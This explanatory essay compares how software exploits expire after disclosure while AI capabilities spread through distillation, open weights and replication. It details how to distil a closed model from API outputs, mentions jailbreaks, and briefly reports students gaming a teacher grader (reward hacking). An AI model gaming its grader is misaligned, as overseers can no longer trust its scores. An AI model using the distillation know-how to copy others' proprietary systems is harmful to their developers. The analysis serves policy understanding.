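# Why AI capabilities spread after disclosure while software exploits expire: distillation, open weights and replication

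## Why a disclosed exploit expires and a disclosed AI capability does not

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer system or take control of it. It loses value once the program's maker learns of the flaw and repairs it. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding flaws in source code. Once a developer has shown, sold or published a capability, it usually persists and spreads, because other people can copy the system, train their own on its outputs or rebuild it from published methods. This difference matters to governments that want to limit exploits and AI capabilities or have each other declare them, because a state can expect an exploit it gives away to lose value but can't expect the same of an AI model.

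A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers find these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. In training, a computer repeatedly makes predictions on a mass of text, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a frontier model, one at or near the best general capability of its time, training compute is very expensive, but answering one question with the finished model costs a tiny fraction as much. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model or train it further. Many frontier developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an API, a paid interface through which customers send prompts and receive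 outputs without holding the weights.

### How long an exploit lasts

A zero-day exploit is code that uses a flaw the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. The exploit works only while the flaw remains in the target's software. The exploit's holder does not control that software, and the people who maintain it want to remove the flaw.

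In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how long exploits last. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They measured an exploit's life from when a developer first found the flaw to when outsiders found it and made it public. Many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate lifespans when some patients are still alive. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the average life was 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84) and the median was 5.07. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53. The type of flaw, the platform, the class of exploit and whether the source code was open made no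 statistically significant difference, though the sample may have been too small to show one because so few exploits in each category had been made public.

The data fit a constant-hazard model, in which an old exploit is about as likely to become public in the coming year as a new one. Since exploits stay secret for 6.9 years on average, the chance that one is still secret after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6.9). This formula gives a yearly risk of disclosure of about 13.5 percent and a median of 4.8 years, which is close to the measured median. It slightly underestimates early disclosures, predicting that a quarter of exploits become public within 2.0 years, while the data show this happening within 1.51 years.

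Ablon and Bogart also give a lower yearly figure for independent rediscovery, estimating that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year. This is the median overlap across one-year windows, and the standard deviation is larger, at 6.79 points. Over the full fourteen years, the overlap was 40 percent. The 5.7 percent and 13.5 percent figures come from different calculations and can't be converted into each other, so each is only a rough estimate of how fast exploits decay. Both also compare one private collection with what became public. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap between two rival governments' secret stockpiles could be higher or lower.

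Exploits expire even when nobody discloses them. The developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said most of their exploits expire because of code churn, the ordinary rewriting of software, which can remove a flaw by accident. They said rediscovery by another researcher was less common, and none believed that a customer's use or a leak had ever ended one of their exploits. In the records, however, 69 of the 207 exploits ended with a security patch and only 21 with a rewrite. Either way, the cause is outside the holder's control. One team said it preferred its flaws to expire after about 18 months because it could then sell new exploits.

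In these figures, "death" means that a flaw is no longer secret, but it can still be used after that. Thirteen of the flaws were in products that nobody maintains any more, so they will never be patched, and the 21 that disappeared in rewrites still work against older versions. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that an attacker can also reuse a weapon until the victim has detected the attack, found the flaw behind it, reverse-engineered the weapon, and written and installed a patch.

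Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that although other weapons also age, cyberweapons differ from them in both degree and kind because their ability to do harm is temporary. How long it lasts depends on the flaw, the attacker's access to it, the payload (the part of the code that does the damage), and who the attacker and defender are. He concludes that this impermanence benefits great powers, changes states' incentives to cooperate on offence, and means military cyber programmes need to be funded differently from conventional weapons. It may also explain why states deploy cyberweapons so rarely compared with espionage tools. The advantage to great powers makes sense, since they can more easily keep paying staff to develop replacements.

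Strategists disagree about whether the risk of expiry leads an exploit's owner to wait or to use it early. Martin Libicki compares a cyberweapon to surprise, which is best saved for when it is most needed. Andrew Krepinevich expects pressure to strike before the advantage disappears. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev think either can happen, depending on the type of weapon and whether the stakes stay constant.

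### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is the best-known exploit that spread and expired at the same time. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it to attack Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for several years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, and in January 2017 published a list of the tools it had. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March without naming who had reported the flaw, according to Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017).

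The Shadow Brokers published the exploits on 14 April 2017. Experts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft patches Windows vulnerabilities exposed in latest Shadow Brokers release* (2017) took them for zero-days and called the release an emergency. Microsoft (2017) announced on 15 April that it had already patched most of the vulnerabilities. Even so, before the end of the month attackers were using one of the exploits, EternalBlue, to take over computers and mine a cryptocurrency, International Business Times reported, citing the security firm Proofpoint. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm began spreading through EternalBlue, encrypting the files on each computer and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 machines in over 150 countries. In June another attack, aimed mainly at Ukraine, spread through the same exploit.

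EternalBlue was disclosed privately to Microsoft, which began its expiry, and later publicly, which spread it. If the Shadow Brokers had published first, that disclosure alone would have done both, because attackers can learn from the code how to use the flaw, and Microsoft can learn what to fix. After 14 April, far more people could use EternalBlue than before, and a patch already existed. Patching was slow because every owner of a Windows machine had to install the update, and WannaCry did its damage during that delay. But each installed update removed one more target for everyone who had the code, including the NSA.

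### What disclosure does to an AI capability

Suppose the Shadow Brokers had instead published the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in Windows. Microsoft could fix every flaw the model found, but that would not disable the model. Its capability depends on computing power and on information (the weights, or the knowledge of how to produce them). The holder has both, and neither depends on a mistake in somebody else's system. Defenders can harden the targets they know about, which may greatly reduce the harm, but the holder can still use the model on something else.

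How far a capability spreads depends on what its developer has disclosed, and "disclosure" covers at least four different acts.

The least a developer can reveal is that the capability exists, through a demonstration or a published test score. Rivals then know that the goal is reachable, so they no longer risk their money on something that may be impossible, but to rebuild the capability independently they still need their own method, data and compute. For exploits, recent evidence suggests that even a small hint can help. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when he could tell them only roughly what it was about, well before the patch was public. This is one developer's account, and searching a known body of code costs much less than training a frontier model.

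A developer that sells access to a model through an API discloses the model's outputs. A customer who collects enough of them can use them to train another model to imitate the first, which is called distillation. The customer never sees the weights and does not need to know how the developer produced them. The developer can close the customer's account, but the customer keeps the outputs already collected.

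Publishing the method, for instance in a paper that describes the model's design, data and training procedure, lets others replicate the work. They avoid the cost of the original research, including failed experiments that were never published, but they still have to pay for the training run and find people who can carry it out.

A recipient who has the weights can skip nearly all of this. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it for other purposes and pass it on. The weights spread in much the same way whether the developer released them or a thief took them, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

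A company can disclose some of these things without the others. It can sell outputs to millions of customers and keep its method secret, or publish the method and hold back the weights. A typical open release, with downloadable weights and a technical report, discloses all four at once. An exploit is simpler because the published code contains both the method and the working tool, and one patch blocks both.

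### Where the contrast weakens

A good attacker keeps many tools and skills after a flaw is closed. *Cyber Warfare* disputes the description of cyberweapons as single-use because it considers only the payload, which is one module of a larger weapon system. The other modules remain when the flaw closes. Ablon and Bogart found that developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a fully working exploit, and they suggest that one reason for the speed was that experts on a platform can reuse building blocks from earlier exploits. Skill does age a little, because new operating system protections can block a whole class of technique, and the researchers who relied on it then have to learn another. An AI model is probably better compared to a hacking team, which lasts and keeps producing exploits, than to a single exploit, although a team is far harder to copy than a model file.

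Some things in AI do expire. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Used through an API, it is close to a software exploit because it depends on a weakness in a system that someone else runs, and the provider can retrain the model or add a filter. The same jailbreak against a downloaded copy keeps working for as long as anyone keeps the file. API access can also be lost. A provider can raise the price, block a country or retire the model, leaving a customer who had only an account with just their old outputs. For AI and other software alike, whether a capability lasts depends on whether its holder relies on a system that someone else can change.

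Models that find software flaws combine the two cases, since each flaw they find can be patched but their ability to find the next one remains. IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved* describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that attackers could have used remotely. A hundred runs cost about $116. Commercial spyware firms already work this way without AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, the vendor NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and moved from one to the next as patches arrived. A capable model makes such a supply cheaper to refill, so the exploits a holder has on a given day would then be a poor guide to what it could do a month later.

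The same models also help defenders, which may shorten the life of every exploit. The RAND data end in March 2016, long before AI systems could search code at this scale, so the life expectancy of 6.9 years could well be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), an article on the Google study, reports that the number of flaws found each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers used an average of 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. The zero-days among them rose from 8 a month to 11, so by subtraction the flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google's analysts say only that it is possible that attackers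 find it easier to have AI tools study patches and announcements than to hunt for new flaws. If they are right, attackers can now learn more from a patch than they used to, and the delay in installing patches that let WannaCry spread has become more dangerous.

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects defenders to come out ahead eventually. Searches for flaws have so far been so sparse that two searchers seldom find the same one (the low overlap in the RAND data would fit this). If AI makes the search thorough, defenders can find most of the flaws an attacker would find and fix them first. He still expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because patches roll out slowly. Aspen Digital, reviewing the months since Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, agrees that repair has not kept pace with faster discovery. It also judges that open-weight models, which anyone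 can download, are approaching parity with Anthropic's closed ones when developers add good supporting software.

If Chauvin is right, a flaw-finding model could one day search well-defended code and find almost nothing, even though its weights and skill had not changed. Similarly, when better models appear, an older model can still do every task it could do at release, but its owner has lost the advantage of being the only one able to do them. A developer's lead can therefore expire quickly while the model's capabilities remain available to everyone who has the weights.

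## How one model is trained on another's outputs

In distillation, one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers first used the method to shrink models. A company would train its own large model, then train a small one to give similar answers at a lower running cost. Much of the procedure also works when someone else owns the teacher and the distiller, the person or company training the student, can only buy answers through an API.

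A distiller can try to copy a teacher's general behaviour or a single skill, such as solving mathematics problems. Copying general behaviour takes prompts from many fields and usually far more data. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a distiller that depends on an API to focus its queries on a few valuable skills. They cite Anthropic's allegation that distillers targeted reasoning, tool use and coding.

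### From prompts to a tested student

The distiller collects prompts, gets the teacher model's answers, discards bad examples, trains a student model on the rest and tests it. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on these steps for reasoning models, which generate a reasoning trace (step-by-step working) before the final answer. Typically, the researchers changed one step, generated 31,600 examples, trained the same student on them and compared its test scores. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, or weights.

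They tried 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. People had written some of the questions for forums and contests, and language models had generated others. In mathematics, the best machine-generated source and the best human-written one did about equally well. Using only the best one or two sources produced better student models than mixing eight or sixteen. Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped.

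The distiller then sends each question to the teacher and stores the answer, along with the reasoning trace if the provider shows it. Guha and colleagues trace this line of work to models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose makers let users see long traces. Because a teacher's outputs vary from one run to the next, the distiller can ask the same question many times. Guha and colleagues found that this enlarged a dataset at least sixteenfold and clearly improved the students. They also found that the better model is not always the better teacher. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the target tests but produced stronger students, so a distiller who can't access the best model may not lose much by using another.

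Outputs can also reach a student without anyone collecting them on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the web pages used to train the company's base model contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models. (A base model is a model that has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training.) DeepSeek says the base model may have acquired knowledge from these answers indirectly, but that the company did not deliberately include synthetic data during pretraining.

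Filtering is easiest where a computer can check the answer, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek sampled answers from a late version of its reasoning model and kept only the correct ones, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples on other tasks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained smaller student models, including Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on roughly 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

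The filtering's contribution is less clear. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking answers, and none significantly improved the student. Perhaps a trace that ends in a wrong answer still contains mostly useful reasoning. If their result holds more widely, a distiller doesn't need to tell the teacher's good answers from its bad ones, at least for short problems of this kind.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each weight adjustment makes the teacher's actual token more likely.

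Finally, the distiller tests the student on problems it has not trained on. A question bank may already contain the test questions, so Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled test items. They also set aside four benchmarks until they had made all their design choices.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A model computes a score for every possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators and argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers are worth copying too. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than the probability it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

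In ordinary use these small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a softened formula:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here *qᵢ* is the teacher's probability for output *i*, *zᵢ* is its raw score, and the sum in the denominator runs over all outputs *j* so that the probabilities add to one. *T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At *T* = 5 they are about 70, 21 and 9 percent. The order is unchanged, but the student now gets a usable signal about the unlikely answers.

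The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, combines this signal with the correct answer where the distiller knows it:

L = α T² × (−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−log p_c)

*pᵢ* is the student's probability for output *i*, softened at the same temperature, and *p_c* is its probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second falls to zero as the student becomes certain of the correct answer. *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which shrinks the first bracket's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about *T*².

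"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network, the student, also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, a student distilled without any examples of the digit 3 still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after a correction for its general bias against answering "3". The correction was chosen using the test set, which flatters the second figure, but even the first is striking for a digit the student had never trained on. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

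A language model makes a choice like this at every token, so a student can match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position in a text. This requires those probabilities, which anyone with the teacher's weights can compute. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the probabilities as unavailable for closed models such as GPT and Gemini.

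### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out a version for machine translation that needs only the teacher's finished text. Their starting point compares whole outputs instead of single words:

L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

Here *x* is the prompt (in translation, the sentence to translate), *y* is a complete output, *q*(*y* | *x*) is the teacher's probability of producing *y* from *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the student's. This sum has too many terms to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-word sequences.

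Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single output, *ŷ*, roughly the one the teacher considers most likely. They found it with beam search, a procedure that builds a sentence word by word while keeping several of the most promising partial sentences. The loss then becomes

L ≈ −log p(ŷ | x) = −Σₖ log p(ŷₖ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ₋₁)

where *ŷₖ* is the *k*-th token of the teacher's output. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's text in place of human text. One output looks like a poor substitute for the whole distribution, since it accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability on average in German-English translation. It worked anyway, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

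An API customer usually can't run beam search on the teacher but can sample from it, an alternative Kim and Rush mention. The full loss is the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the teacher's outputs, weighted by how often the teacher produces each one, so averaging over sampled answers estimates it. Sampling more answers to the same question improves the estimate.

A little algebra shows how far text alone could go. The full loss equals a constant that depends only on the teacher, plus a quantity called the KL divergence,

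D(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

which is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. With enough samples, and a student large enough to represent the teacher's behaviour, training on text would in principle reproduce that behaviour on the chosen prompts. Hiding the probabilities makes copying less efficient, because each sampled token reveals one choice instead of the whole distribution, but it does not prevent it. The mathematics guarantees nothing about prompts the distiller never sent.

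### Why errors compound on long tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. A distiller can record a teacher doing these tasks and train the student to repeat its actions. Robotics researchers studied this method, called imitation learning, long before language models became capable agents.

The recordings cover only situations the teacher got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how this can hurt the student's performance. If a student picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in situations like those in the recordings, and a task has *H* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, the student's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as *H*²*ε*.

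The expected loss can grow with the square of the task's length because an early mistake can affect every later step. In the worst case, one mistake puts the student somewhere unfamiliar and it fails at every step from then on. In a task of *H* steps, a first mistake at step one loses *H* steps, one at step two loses *H* − 1, and so on. The chance of making the first mistake is about *ε* at each step, so the expected loss is about *ε*(*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = *εH*(*H* + 1)/2.

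Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The student attempts the task, and the teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. These corrections go into the dataset, the student trains again, and the cycle repeats. If the student's error rate in its own situations is *ε*, the extra cost is at most *uHε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. (The full guarantee for DAgger adds a small constant.)

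For an error rate of one in a thousand, the *H*²*ε* limit is 0.4 on a task of 20 steps and 6.4 on a task of 80. With corrections and *u* = 2, the limits are 0.04 and 0.16. Making the task four times longer multiplies the first limit by sixteen and the second by four. Corrections lower the limit only when the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but if it deletes the only copy of a database, *u* may be as large as the rest of the task.

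These are worst-case limits, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying can do better. The analysis covers a student that uses the same weights at every step and is trained with the logarithmic loss, the kind used for language models. When the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the gap between the student's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with length. When the expert's actions involve chance, as a sampled language model's do, the gap can still grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. The main results also assume that the student can represent the expert's behaviour, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. Theory therefore doesn't settle how bad the problem is for language models, and it has to be measured.

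In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained student models on an expert model's work repairing software, a task that can take up to 80 turns. They found that as a task went on, the students encountered situations less and less like the expert's. They then had the student start a task and the expert take over partway through. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, after which the expert found it and wrote a working repair. Training on the expert's part of such runs, rather than on complete expert runs, raised the share of solved problems by a relative 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

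Filtering mattered more here than in the experiments on short problems. Some runs passed every software test but contained long loops in which the agent read file after file in small pieces. Training on these runs made the student model much worse, so Lauffer and colleagues discarded any run with three identical actions in a row or at least twenty consecutive file-reading commands.

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger more closely. They mixed student and teacher turns within each run and recorded the teacher's preferred action at every turn. On a standard set of real software problems, their 8-billion-parameter student solved 7.7 percent before training, 23.4 percent after plain imitation and 29.8 percent after the DAgger-style training. Plain imitation accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain. The remaining 6.4 points equal about 30 of the 466 problems they could run, so the exact size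 of the advantage is uncertain. Compounding errors seem to make copied agents noticeably worse at long tasks, but copying is still useful.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to single tokens. ("Policy" is the technical word for a model's way of choosing actions, and "on-policy" data come from the model in training.) The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token at each point. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general form of the method. A common version, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, write it, minimises the average of

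Σₖ Σᵥ p(v | cₖ) log [ p(v | cₖ) / q(v | cₖ) ]

over answers that the student generates. *cₖ* is the prompt plus the first *k* − 1 tokens of the student's answer, *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, and *p* and *q* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. The expression is zero when the two agree at every point the student actually reached.

This is the reverse of the divergence in the previous formulas, with *p* and *q* exchanged. The direction matters when the student is too small to copy everything. The original direction trains the student to cover everything the teacher might produce, which can lead it to assign probability to text the teacher would almost never generate. The reversed form trains it to concentrate on outputs the teacher is likely to produce, but its outputs vary less. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task.

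The method has two practical limits. First, a weak student's early attempts may be so bad that the teacher's feedback on them is of little use, so Agarwal and colleagues start with students that have already had ordinary fine-tuning. Second, the method requires the teacher's token probabilities, though not necessarily all of them. Zheng and colleagues compare only the student's sixteen most probable tokens at each point. Someone with a copy of the teacher's weights can easily compute these probabilities.

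A customer who gets only text from the teacher can still use the correction methods of Li and colleagues and of Lauffer and colleagues, by sending the teacher the student's unfinished attempt and asking for the next action. Lauffer and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher for their larger student. The distiller needs access to the teacher throughout training, because nobody can predict which situations the student will get into, so the corrections stop if the provider closes the account.

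### The teacher as grader

The teacher can also score the student's answers instead of providing example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The distiller has the student generate several answers to a question, has the teacher score each one, and uses the scores as rewards.

DeepSeek's RL method, GRPO, shows how scores can become a training signal. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

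Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

*Aᵢ* is the advantage of answer *i*, *rᵢ* is its reward, mean(*r*) is the group's average reward, and std(*r*) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. If a teacher gives four answers scores of 9, 6, 6 and 3, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the other two have almost no effect. If all four get the same score, the group provides no training signal.

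A distiller can combine training on a reward with copying the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues give an objective that adds the reward, weighted by 1 − *α*, and subtracts the student's divergence from the teacher, weighted by *α*. At *α* = 1 the objective is pure distillation, and lower values let the student depart from the teacher when doing so earns a higher reward.

The teacher model can grade the student's answers through a text-only API. A score takes very few output tokens, although the provider also charges for reading the answers. But a score contains much less information than a worked solution. The student also has to produce some good answers by itself before grading can reinforce them, so a distiller would probably use demonstrations first.

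A student can also learn to exploit a teacher model that grades its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the student may find shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers, and that this becomes more likely as training continues. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to check mathematics and coding answers. A teacher's grades are most useful where no such rules exist, as in judging an essay, but these shortcuts are also hardest to notice there.

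### What distillation costs

The following example is illustrative. It uses a dataset the size of DeepSeek's and round figures for everything else.

Suppose a distiller buys 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each, including the reasoning traces. At $20 per million output tokens, those 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000. Prompts would add to the total, and discarding half the answers would double the cost per answer kept.

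A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. One pass through the data with a 32-billion-parameter student therefore takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Pretraining a base model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is 4,500 times as much. Even five passes through the distillation data would use only about a tenth of one percent of the pretraining compute. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1 gives a similar figure. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

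If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, one pass of distillation takes about 530 chip-hours and costs around $1,100. Pretraining takes 2.4 million chip-hours and costs about $4.8 million. On these assumptions, the teacher's answers cost over seventy times as much as the training that uses them, and the two together cost less than 2 percent as much as pretraining.

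These totals leave out salaries, failed experiments and the work of choosing prompts. Guha and colleagues call a thorough search of possible recipes prohibitively expensive for many researchers. A distiller who copies a published recipe avoids most of that expense. Repeated corrections during agent training would also add to the API bill.

Distillation is cheap because someone has already paid to train the base model. The student can learn from 4 billion tokens because it has already been trained on trillions, and it can often produce parts of the desired behaviour before it is trained on any of the teacher's answers. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had trained and published, as students. A developer without a suitable base model would have to pay for pretraining first, and $80,000 worth of answers would do little to reduce that cost.

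## What imitation passes on and what it leaves behind

How much a student model learns from its teacher varies greatly by skill. In 2023, researchers found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its style but little of its knowledge. In 2025, students trained on reasoning traces scored within a few points of their teachers on hard mathematics.

### Early copies of ChatGPT

Stanford Alpaca made cheap imitation widely known in March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which Meta had released to researchers, on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They put the cost below $600. In a small blind comparison, members of the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Other groups then made similar claims, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models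 would soon lose their advantage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this more strictly. They trained three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal or better.

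The copies did much worse on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 before it was trained on the conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training did not improve scores on any benchmark the researchers tried, including coding and general knowledge. Adding more conversations didn't help either, but starting from a larger base model did.

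The crowd workers seem to have responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13 percent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the copy did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for ChatGPT itself on a second attempt. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy both explained a machine-learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong. Few crowd workers could have spotted the errors without knowing the subject.

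Copying a single skill worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on those instead. Its score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of the gain may be due to format, because the test counts only exact matches. The answers in the 6,000 examples were a few words long, while the model trained on the posted conversations had learned to write paragraphs.

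Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. Fine-tuning on a better model's answers can do harm, since a student model that lacks the facts behind an answer may learn to guess confidently. The copies did easily learn to decline requests much as ChatGPT did, which made their text less toxic than that of their base models.

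They also pointed out that they had tried only simple data collection methods and plain fine-tuning. The ChatGPT conversations that users had posted contained finished answers but little of the working behind them. The training data in the 2025 experiments included more of that working.

### Training on the working as well as the answer

In the best-known of these experiments, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had curated with DeepSeek-R1, in two or three passes and without RL. The table gives some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, as percentages. AIME is an American mathematics exam for strong school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

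| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

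The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on both mathematics tests, but was far behind it on science and programming. GPT-4o didn't produce long reasoning traces, so the comparison partly measures the value of working through a problem at length.

DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but it says this filter can't catch paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated. Some of the mathematics scores for both the teacher and student models could therefore be too high.

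A much smaller dataset also worked. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and reached 56.7 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0 percent. The exam has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers.

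The researchers chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000. They dropped the ones that two Qwen models could already answer and sampled from 50 subject areas with a preference for long traces. Choosing at random, or by length or variety alone, gave AIME scores around 30 percent worse on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000.

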